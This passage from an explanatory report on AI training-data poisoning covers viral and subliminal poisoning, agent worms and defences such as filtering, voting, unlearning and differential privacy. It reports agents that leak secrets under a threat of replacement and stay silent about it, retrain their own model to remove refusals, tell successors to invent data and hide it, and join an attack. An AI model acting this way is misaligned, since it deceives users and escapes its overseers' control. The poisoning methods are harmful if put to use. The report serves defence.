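If the synthetic dataset is as large as the original, dividing these shares by the 2% that the attacker planted gives *R* for the first step. For the false value of *e*, *R* is about 0.11 with ordinary poisoning and 31 with the best version of VIA. Growth that fast cannot continue, because the poisoned share can rise at most 1.6-fold from 62%. But the infection can persist. When Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's output, the ordinary attack lost most of its effect after the first generation, while VIA's success rate held steady and sometimes rose.

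An attack that marks most of a model's answers is also easy to notice by reading a sample of the data. In one of the paper's examples, a travel itinerary for Africa suddenly insults the politician. Liang and colleagues tried to disguise the insertions by having a language model write connecting sentences around them. A filter that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is caught 87% of the insertions placed at random, but only about 30% of the disguised ones. In two of the three cases, however, the disguise sharply reduced the spread. For *e*, the share of infected answers fell from 57% to 14%.

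The tests also favoured the attacker because the questions used to generate synthetic data came from the same datasets as the poisoned examples, though from different parts of them. A developer who used very different questions might collect less of the poison.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

VIA leaves text that a person can read, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data contains nothing suspicious to find. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, the student was much more likely than before the fine-tuning to name the teacher's.

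They explained the effect by the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Call the student's starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. For an input *x*, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

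$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

where η is the learning rate. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever *x* is, and learning the teacher's numbers can bring its taste in animals along too. If the student started from different weights, its *J* would also be different, and the argument would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from independent random weights.

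Later work has weakened that condition but not removed it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small open models whose training histories are public, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the comparison students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

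| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Without a shared base model, the effect can still occur, but it is usually rare and small. Some models pass on a preference well but pick one up badly. Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that passed preferences between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than lists of numbers.

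Part of the signal seems to be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% survived in a larger family of models. Checking each list for suspicious content would find nothing, because the bias shows only in the statistics of many lists.

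Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer of preferences was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect in Pythia with full fine-tuning. The two teams used very different models, so both results may be correct.

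Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. At the best rank, a student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50% of answers when that instruction was present but in only 13% when it was missing, compared with 9% before training. The effect may be less fragile in practice than in the laboratory, because a company that trains on its product's own chats will probably use the same instructions in training and in service.

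Subliminal learning could therefore complicate a repair at Fenwick. Suppose its staff discover a poisoned model, restore an older, clean version, and retrain it on the month's chats after deleting everything that looks wrong. The poisoned version wrote half of every chat, and transfer is strongest when the two models are nearly the same, as they are here. No one has tested this with customer service chats. A general leaning, such as a careless attitude to account security, seems more likely to transfer than an eleven-digit phone number.

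### Agents that pass material to each other

Poison can spread much faster between agents than through training, because an agent only has to send a message. Researchers gave an early demonstration in 2024 with Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. It attacked email assistants that kept incoming mail in a retrieval store. An email carried an instruction to copy that same instruction into the assistant's replies, so each reply could infect the next person's assistant. The researchers ran it in a test environment against models that are now old, but a worm of this kind still needs only an assistant that reads strangers' text and writes to other people.

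In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let agents interact more freely. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw, the open-source system in Dash and colleagues' memory tests. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, persistent memory and access to a chat server, which it shared with its owner and in some cases with other agents. The agents could also rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions, which the software loaded on every turn, so a bad idea from a conversation could become a standing rule.

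The eleven cases the researchers describe include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous claims with each other. The researchers looked for one clear example of each kind of failure and did not try to measure rates, so nobody can work out *R* from their results. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. On the other hand, the agents rarely acted without a human prompt, which kept *f* low. More autonomous agents would probably have passed on more.

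A test by the AI company AE Studio gives some idea of what determines *s*. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes the test, in which nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but joining it meant handing over the token and running an unknown script. Over 181 trials, the agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums the figures were 2% and 0%, so the presence of other agents made a large difference.

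The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in all 50 trials, while some cheaper models gave up the token fairly often. A warning that failure would lead to their replacement also raised the share of agents that ran the script from 19% to 34%. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when asked directly.

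This was only one step of a chain, because the agents that ran the script did not go on to recruit others. But it suggests that a company can lower *R* considerably by choosing a model that refuses, at least until attackers find a request it accepts. At Fenwick, the scheduling agent also has a reason to trust the assistant, which normally sends it genuine jobs. It may therefore be more likely to follow a planted instruction in a job request from the assistant than the same words from a stranger.

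### Agents that retrain their own model

An agent with enough access can change its own weights. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a test that Irregular, an AI security lab, published in September 2026. The lab gave a coding agent full access to a computer and asked it to look after an application that translated ordinary requests into an invented query language called "kelp". Users were complaining of wrong answers, and the lab asked the agent to make sure the application handled their queries, without mentioning training.

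The agent fine-tuned the Qwen model behind the application and deployed the new version instead of repairing the application's code. The agent ran on the same model, so it had changed itself. Irregular had planted six invented values in the material the agent used for training, including an API key, an email address and a home address. The new model could reproduce those three without access to the original files, but it did not reproduce the other three, which were arbitrary strings.

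For Fenwick, the important change is who can reach the secret. If a maintenance agent fine-tunes the assistant on customer files to improve its answers, a customer's address moves from behind the permission check into weights that serve everyone. Poisoned records could then make the model more likely to reveal it. The protection is lost without any attack, and an engineer may only have asked the agent to stop the assistant from getting addresses wrong.

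In Irregular's second test, the lab trained a model to refuse questions about a list of invented competitors, then told the agent that the application was turning away too many users. The agent wrote a program to produce training examples about the forbidden names, because the model would have refused to write them, and trained the model on them until the refusals stopped. An agent told to reduce complaints may treat a company's deliberate refusals as faults.

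TechRadar does not report how often the agents behaved this way. Few companies would leave training data, spare computing power and the controls of a live model within one agent's reach. But the test shows that an agent can do this without being told to train anything, and Irregular expects agents in ordinary use to find similar workarounds.

Agents that improve themselves can become less safe even when no user complains about refusals. They may rewrite their memory, tools and working methods as well as their weights, and they keep the changes that helped with their tasks. Those changes are seldom scored for safety, so it can decay as a side effect, for example when a harmful step becomes a fixed part of a skill. Developers also have less control than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the agent collects its own training examples and there may be no stage at which anyone can add examples of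 safe behaviour. An attacker who understood the process would only have to influence it slightly.

### Has any of this happened outside a test?

Liang and colleagues tested the longest chain in which each step built on the last, at five generations, but a single team played the attacker, the first developer and every later one. The subliminal learning experiments covered one step, from teacher to student. Irregular's test ran from a maintenance request to a leaked value, using secrets the lab had invented. None of these experiments followed one outsider's contribution from a company's chats into another company's model and on to a leak. Multiplying the separate success rates would give a poor estimate of the success rate for the whole path, since each team chose conditions that suited its own step.

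Some individual links have occurred in real systems. If the security researcher Pliny's account is right, as Banerjee and Aarne accept, text planted in public code repositories reached DeepSeek R1, but this was a single step from a document to a model. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case with no attacker. Its agents write summaries of long tasks so that another copy of the model can continue without the full history. According to the Hungarian news report *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (Origo, 2026), one agent that could not find the data for a financial spreadsheet told its successor to invent plausible figures and to mention this only if the user asked.

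OpenAI searched its training data and found 27 summaries that urged the next model to get around its rules. The successor seems to have ignored the message in some cases but followed it in at least one. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem. The number is tiny compared with the amount of text a laboratory trains on, though the search may have missed others. But a model trained on such summaries could learn to write more of them, and text passed from one session to the next would then also affect the model's weights.

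The largest known case of agents influencing each other began in a test and spread beyond it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had worked out how to exchange messages, and that 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The idea and the means of spreading it both came from the agents, not from an outsider, so this was not poisoning. With 1,200 agents on one message board, *c* was already very large.

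## Can poisoned material be kept out of training, or removed afterwards?

A company can act against poisoned data when it arrives, while the model trains, or after somebody notices the damage. Filters catch crude poison but miss most poison that looks like ordinary data. Limits on each contributor make an attack harder but don't prevent it. The most reliable repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, which works only if the company finds nearly all of it.

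### Filtering the contributions

Furukawa and Oprea tried to filter out their own attack, in which a few poisoned records teach a model to reveal other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 ordinary maths problems and ran three anomaly detectors, which flag the records least like normal text. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also had a language model judge whether each record was relevant, responsive and safe.

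Each filter's F1 score combines its precision, *P*, and its recall, *R*. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags.

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 1 only if the filter flags all the poison and nothing else, and it is low if either measure is low.

The best detector, applied to the answers, had a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. The language model's F1 was 0.024. Its precision was 0.017, slightly lower than random picking would give, since about 2% of the records were poisoned. Five of the nine detector set-ups found no poison. The researchers gave the detectors an advantage that a company would lack by setting them to flag 2% of the records, the true share of poison.

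The best filter would have left about 60 of the 100 poisoned records. In the main experiments, 50 poisoned records nearly quadrupled the leakage from one model, so filtering might have reduced the harm very little. The researchers did not retrain on the filtered data to check.

The poisoned records are hard to spot because each one is a reasonable exchange. A user asks for a maths question and gets a good one, and nothing in it is false, harmful or off the subject. A company that knew about this attack could drop every record in which a user asks for a question, with little effect on Fenwick's customers, but this rule would not stop attacks the company does not know about.

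Filtering can fail even when the defender knows the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, the transfer of a preference through lists of numbers, to everyday requests and answers. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target, and every answer in which a second model detected any favour towards it. The remaining answers included "59°", for a temperature conversion. Models fine-tuned on these answers still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader. The preference also passed between companies' models, from Google's Gemma 3, which wrote the data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

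The researchers tried eleven treatments of the poisoned data, including a control that removed a random tenth of it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after four of these treatments. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Treatment | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
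| Filtered by a model that knew the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer reworded by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Filtered by a classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewording helped a good deal against three of the attacks, and the classifier stopped the Stalin attack, but no treatment stopped all four attacks. The fully informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records, but the same kind of filter caught every record of an older attack that used an odd trigger word. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models link subjects with subtle patterns of wording during pre-training, so a slight slant across thousands of answers can carry a preference that no single answer reveals. They have not identified those patterns.

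This attack is a smaller threat to a company that learns from its customers than the table suggests. In the main experiments every record was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of poisoned records. A set with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is also 40%. Dilution protects against this attack, though it did little against the triggers that Souly and colleagues planted. No Fenwick customer writes 40% of the chats, but a contractor who sells ready-made training data, or a model that generates it, could supply that share.

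### Limiting what each person can contribute

A company can also control who contributes and how much, regardless of what the text contains. Each control removes something that the attacks on user feedback rely on, but none stops an attacker with many accounts.

| Control | What it takes from the attacker | What is left to someone with many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Verify accounts | Free and unlimited identities | Buying or hijacking real accounts |
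| Cap each account's contribution | The ability to supply all the poison alone | Spreading the poison thinly |
| Exclude ratings given in contrived contexts | A way to get any chosen claim out of the model and reward it | Rewarding faults the model already has |
| Record where each item came from | Anonymity once the poison is in the data | Using accounts with no visible connection |

If an attack needs *P* poisoned records in one round of training and the company accepts at most *c* from each account, the attacker needs at least *P*/*c* accounts. Hillel and colleagues got a significant effect from 100 poisoned ratings, so with a cap of five a week, an attacker would need 20 accounts. These are easy to open where an account needs only an email address, but at Fenwick they would require 20 broadband contracts. Fenwick would lose few honest ratings, since few honest customers rate more than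 five chats a week. However, neither this team nor Furukawa and Oprea tested a cap. An attacker might also send five ratings a week from one account for 20 weeks, which could work if Fenwick reuses old chats.

Attackers can also use honest people's accounts. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons that put a company's text into the visitor's own assistant. A similar link could make verified customers send poisoned material without knowing it, and each of them would stay well under the cap.

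When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the model's responses as well as the ratings, the model gave the planted falsehood in 93% of open answers. Ratings alone had almost no effect. A company should therefore train on conversations that its own system recorded and refuse transcripts that users upload, since users could have written the model's responses themselves.

The request for a random choice gets round this restriction by putting the false claim in the prompt. A company could ignore a rating whenever the claim in the answer already appears in the user's message, but this would also discard some honest feedback, such as ratings from customers who ask whether a rumour about refunds is true. Searching for particular phrases wouldn't be enough, because the attack worked about as well when the researchers reworded the request.

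Even under this rule, the attacker can wait for the model to make a mistake by itself and then reward it. The formula for ratings, 2*p*(1 − *p*), gives an average push of 0.18 per prompt for a fault that appears in a tenth of answers, compared with 0.5 for one that appears in half. So the rule would probably stop the spread of invented facts, which the model almost never produces by itself, but only slow the spread of a habit such as writing insecure code.

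Provenance records let a company that has found one poisoned item remove everything else from the same account and see which versions of the model trained on that material, but they do not block poisoned material from getting in. Banerjee and Aarne say that data auditing consists of filters and provenance records, and judge that both need much more development.

### Voting among separately trained models

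Another approach is to limit what poison can do once it gets into the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the data into groups, trained a separate model on each group, and had the models vote on every new input. They assigned each record to a group using a fixed calculation on its contents, so adding one record never moves the others.

Each poisoned record goes into only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. As with voting on retrieved passages, the leading answer stays ahead if its lead was more than twice the number of changed votes. If 50 models split 35 to 15, nine changed votes leave the answer ahead 26 to 24, and a tenth would produce a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the poison contains, and nobody has to detect it. Altering an existing record can change two votes, because the altered version may land in a different group.

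The price is accuracy, since each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories:

| Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images that at least half of the test results withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

With more groups, an attacker has to overturn more votes, but beyond a certain point the models become so poor that their votes are spread across different answers. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and with 1,200 groups of 50 digits each, the vote was still 95.9% accurate and half of the results withstood 448 poisoned images.

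A guarantee that covers nine poisoned records gives little protection against someone who can send hundreds. A company could instead put all the records from an account in the same group. By the same argument, an attacker with one account could then change only one vote, however many chats he sent, and the guarantee would cover a number of accounts instead of a number of records.

Voting also makes a model slower to use. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced the training time by making each model smaller. Sixteen small image classifiers took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one large classifier, but they took 119.4 seconds to classify 50,000 images instead of 14.8.

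Voting works poorly for language models because fifty models may agree about a refund but word it in fifty ways, so no answer gets a second vote. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but every token depends on the ones before it, so a change early in an answer undermines the guarantee against poisoning for everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models agree on each token before any of them continues, and rate a passage's protection by that of its least protected token.

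Training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote worked best where the answers had a fixed form. Researchers fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on a different 100 examples of choosing among 150 software tools. In the median test, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote settle on a different tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies side by side would restore the speed but take far more hardware.

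For free text, with 20 models and nine poisoned preference pairs, basic voting could guarantee the first token for between 10% and 46% of prompts, depending on the model. On average it guaranteed less than one token.

Voting did much better against a real attack than its guarantee implies. When a tenth of the preference data was poisoned, the attack's success on one model fell from 48.9% to 5.73%. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because that much poison reaches all 20 groups. Perhaps each model was trained on too few poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, which would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but Ghitu and Wicker did not test this. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so poison in the pre-training data would reach every copy.

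Fenwick could use voting for a few decisions with fixed options, such as whether to grant a credit, and leave the conversation to a single model.

### When the batches never stop coming

Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers one fixed dataset, whereas Fenwick's model starts each Sunday from the previous week's weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this situation as a game. The attacker poisons some of the batches, and the defender controls how far each batch can move the weights. The weights after batch *t*, written *w*ₜ, are the values of *w* that minimise

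$$L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

Here *L*ₜ is the average loss on the examples in the batch. The last term penalises moving away from the previous weights, and the defender chooses *H*ₜ, which sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. A weak penalty lets poisoned examples change the model, while an extremely strong one keeps the weights from changing at all.

The defender succeeds if the model's error shrinks to zero as clean and poisoned batches accumulate. Whether anyone can guarantee that depends on the attack:

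| Batches poisoned | Poison in each batch | Guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share, for ever | Pushes consistently in one direction, even if its size is limited | No |
| A fixed share, for ever | Unlimited in size | No |
| A fixed number in total | Unlimited in size | Yes |
| A fixed share, for ever | Limited in size, with errors that average out to zero | Yes |

A fraudster who submits the same refund number every week pushes consistently in one direction. This steady poisoning is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data, so a defence strict enough to keep out the false number would also keep out a genuine new number from Fenwick.

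Occasional attacks are easier to catch because they cause a jump in the weights. But a jump may also mean that a clean batch is correcting a model that earlier batches corrupted. Hu and Duan avoid this problem with a test that compares the last two updates and cancels the effect of all earlier ones. If the test raises an alarm, the system discards both updates. The error left by *K* poisoned batches out of *T* is then at most proportional to *K*²/*T*. With ten poisoned batches, it therefore takes 100 times as many batches in total to reach the same error bound as with one.

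The negative result rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't mean that every steady attack succeeds. Hu and Duan proved the positive results for linear regression, which is far simpler than a chatbot, and assumed that the attacker alters only the answers in the data. Their framework leaves out systems that store old examples and mix them into each batch. In their experiments with image classifiers, the test caught all ten poisoned batches out of 100. A method that stored old examples resisted these occasional attacks better than the penalty alone, but did worse when nearly every batch was poisoned.

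### Finding the poison and retraining without it

If Fenwick discovers that its assistant has been giving customers the wrong refund number, staff can search the training chats for that number. They can't search for a bad habit this way, but they can work backwards from the behaviour to the training examples that may have caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model's output would change if a particular training example had been missing. The examples with the most influence on the bad output are suspect. This would probably do little against Phantom Transfer, where thousands of records each contribute a small part of the effect.

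Once it has a list of suspect chats, Fenwick can restore the last version of the model from before the earliest poisoned chat and retrain it on the later chats, leaving out the suspect ones. The longer the poison went unnoticed, the more retraining this takes. The remaining chats also include text that the poisoned model wrote, which may carry some of its biases.

Researchers judge other ways of removing data against retraining the model without it. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that retraining fails if the company has found only part of the poison, because the rest trains the trigger into the model again. If the number of poisoned documents matters as it did in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, a company that finds 80% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 50, which is too few to work. If the attacker planted 1,500, the same detection rate leaves 300, which is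 enough.

Schoepf and Foster took a technique that weakens the weights most important to the known poison and made it less sensitive to outliers. Their method reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the older technique.

### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. Exact methods retrain without those records, while approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights, which takes much less computation. Privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data drove much of this work, but unlearning also looked like a way to remove the effects of poisoning with little computation.

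*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate methods for removing the influence of poisoned records from a trained model. The models were an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Each method had a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method matched retraining without those records across all the attacks.

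The simplest method, further training on the clean data, undid much of the damage from poison meant to lower overall accuracy. It raised the accuracy of a classifier trained with 1,250 poisoned images from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained for the same number of passes. It usually failed against targeted poison, which is aimed at particular images. Another method, training the model to do worse on the poisoned records, helped with targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. Against the poison meant to lower accuracy, it left the classifier guessing at random.

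Most of the unlearning methods passed the usual check, a membership inference test on the deleted records, which wrongly suggested that they worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran a more sensitive check. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a copy of the noise, and found that the model's responses still correlated with it after unlearning.

The team offer two explanations, which they checked on simple models. Poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data, so a small amount of computation can't move them back. It also moves them in a direction nearly perpendicular to those in which clean data moves them, so training on more clean data barely reverses the change. This may explain why Souly and colleagues had more success against their German backdoor. They trained on examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour, which a company can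 do only if it knows what the behaviour is.

Later work has mostly supported the 2024 result. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on poisoned image classifiers and found that success varied greatly with the attack and the setting. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports that unlearning can preserve a planted backdoor or even strengthen it. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), unlearned and retrained models can still be told apart even when none of the data was poisoned. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, treats poison as an especially informative test. A model can stop repeating the deleted records but keep the behaviour they taught it. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested small, old models, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones, but a company that relies on approximate unlearning has to show that it worked.

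Attackers can also exploit deletion requests. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit specially designed data and then ask for its removal, which makes some unlearning methods need much more time and computation. Fenwick could avoid this by collecting deletion requests and retraining on a fixed schedule, so that the amount of computation would not depend on what anyone had submitted. Customers would then have to wait longer for their data to be removed from the model.

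## What limits the leakage of learned material?

Differential privacy adds randomness to training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record. The limit holds even if an attacker has poisoned the rest of the data, but the method makes today's language models noticeably worse, particularly at recalling facts. Simpler measures, such as removing personal details or hiding the model's probabilities, each stop certain attacks but not others.

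### Hiding one record in the noise

Survey researchers have long used a simple version of the idea. To ask whether people have cheated on their taxes, they have each person toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. Anyone who gets heads tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A tax cheat says "yes" three times in four, and an honest taxpayer one time in four. The researchers can still work out the overall rate of cheating, but a "yes" from one person proves little, because it is only three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer.

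Differential privacy applies the same kind of limit to a whole training run. Let *S* and *S*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let *M* be the training procedure and *E* any set of outcomes, such as all the models that would reveal a certain address. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta$$

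The inequality must also hold with *S* and *S*′ swapped. One record can multiply a probability by at most *e*^ε. For the coin tosses this factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If ε and δ were both 0, no record could have any effect and the model could learn nothing. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published a few people's records in full could satisfy the inequality.

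The guarantee covers anything an attacker does with the finished model, including reading its probabilities or examining its weights, since none of this uses the training data again.

The standard way to train a neural network like this is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It changes how the model learns from each batch of records:

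1. For each record, the software computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to the weights that the record calls for.
2. It clips the gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length *C*, the software shrinks it to *C* and keeps its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and divides by the number of records.
4. It moves the weights by the result and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

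In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), slightly simplified, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right),\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

where *gᵢ* is the gradient for record *i*, *B* is the number of records in the batch and *z* is the noise. The setting σ fixes how large the noise is compared with *C*, the most that any one record can contribute.

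Suppose a customer's unusual address produces a gradient of length 20 while the clipping limit *C* is 1. Clipping cuts its influence to a twentieth, and the noise hides much of what remains. The software must clip before averaging, so it needs a separate gradient for every record. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) identifies computing these gradients as the slowest part of the method. The software adds noise once per batch, so larger batches dilute it. For this reason Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences to train VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. When *VaultGemma* (2025) came out, the model was the largest openly released language model trained privately from the start.

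### What the guarantee is worth for one secret

Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in one training record. An attacker who guesses without any help from that record is right with probability 10⁻⁹. If the training satisfies ε = 8, the attacker's chance after studying the model is at most

$$e^{8}\times10^{-9}+\delta\approx3\times10^{-6}+\delta$$

or about one in 335,000 if δ is negligible. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would be more than three times as large as the rest of the bound, so a company that publishes only its ε may be leaving out the bigger number.

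The limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that it therefore also holds against an attacker who wrote some of those records. No poisoning attack can raise the chance above three in a million. None of the other defences against poisoned training offers such a limit.

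The same ε gives much less protection to a secret with few possible values. If the former partner of Fenwick's customer has narrowed her address down to five candidates, he has a 20% chance of guessing right without the model. At ε = 8 the formula's upper limit on his chance is about 596, which is above 1 and so rules out almost nothing. At ε = 1 the limit is *e* × 0.2, or 54%.

Many developers treat any ε below 10 as acceptable. Kulynych and colleagues show that ε and δ can overstate a method's risk, and that using the full trade-off between false alarms and missed detections gives tighter limits. They applied this approach to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the government released with ε = 10.6. A standard analysis limits an attacker's worst-case gain over guessing only to more than 99 percentage points, while theirs limits it to 52. For a disease that one person in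 10,000 has, the gain is below 0.001 points. Developers who measure risk this way can add about 20% less noise for the same protection. In one test with GPT-2, this raised text classification accuracy from 52% to 70%.

### Records, people and accounts

A guarantee for one record weakens quickly for several. If each record has a limit of ε, a group of *k* records has a limit of *k*ε, and the δ term grows too. Suppose a fraudster plants 50 records in a model trained at ε = 1, and the model would otherwise give his refund number once in a billion answers. The bound allows the planted records to multiply that probability by

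$$e^{50}\approx5\times10^{21}$$

which is meaningless, because no probability can exceed 1. Even 21 records are enough to empty the bound, since *e*²¹ is more than a billion. This doesn't prove that 50 records would succeed, only that the theorem can't rule it out. Protection per record therefore stops a poisoner from using the model to learn one customer's secret, but gives no guarantee against a determined poisoner who wants to change what the model tells everyone.

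Honest customers lose protection in the same way. At ε = 8, a customer who gives Fenwick the same nine-digit number in three separate chats has a combined limit of 24. The limit on the chance of guessing her number is then *e*²⁴ × 10⁻⁹, or about 26, and because this is above 1, the guarantee no longer protects the number. VaultGemma's limit of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google counted repeated sequences separately. Its sampling could include one document up to seven times. If each copy landed in a different sequence, the limit on the chance of guessing a nine-digit number in that document would rise from about one in 130 million to one in 750.

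A company's privacy claim means little unless the company says what unit of data it protects. For example, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects only a person's choice between two responses, not the text of the chat.

Protection per user treats everything from one account as a single unit. The software combines all of a customer's records before clipping, so she can't move the weights further with 300 chats than with one. Her three mentions of the same number count once, and a fraudster with a single account has a limit of ε however much he writes. With 50 accounts his limit is 50ε again, and at ε = 1 he needs only 21 accounts to escape the bound. The guarantee therefore depends on Fenwick's checks on who opens an account. It also doesn't cover a secret that other people mention, such as an address that a neighbour types in while reporting the same fault.

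Per-user protection usually lowers the model's quality, because Fenwick has fewer customers than chats and the noise has to hide each customer's whole contribution. Reusing chats in weekly training also weakens the protection. If Fenwick trains on a chat on 20 Sundays at ε = 1 each time, the total ε is 20 by simple addition, though tighter accounting would give a lower total. Using each chat once avoids this, because later training on other people's chats doesn't weaken the protection of the old ones.

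### Can an attacker still find the secret by probing?

*Loss Landscape Poisoning*, whose decoys force a model to memorise a stranger's secret, reports that DP-SGD stops the model from producing that secret but still leaves it recoverable. The researchers measured how much lower the model's loss was on each candidate number than on slightly altered versions of it, and ranked the candidates by that gap. They tried this on one nine-digit secret in GPT-2 Small, with poisoned data and six levels of noise:

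| Noise (σ) | ε | Loss on held-out text | Rank of the true secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | 51st to 100th |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | 51st to 100th |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 6th to 50th |
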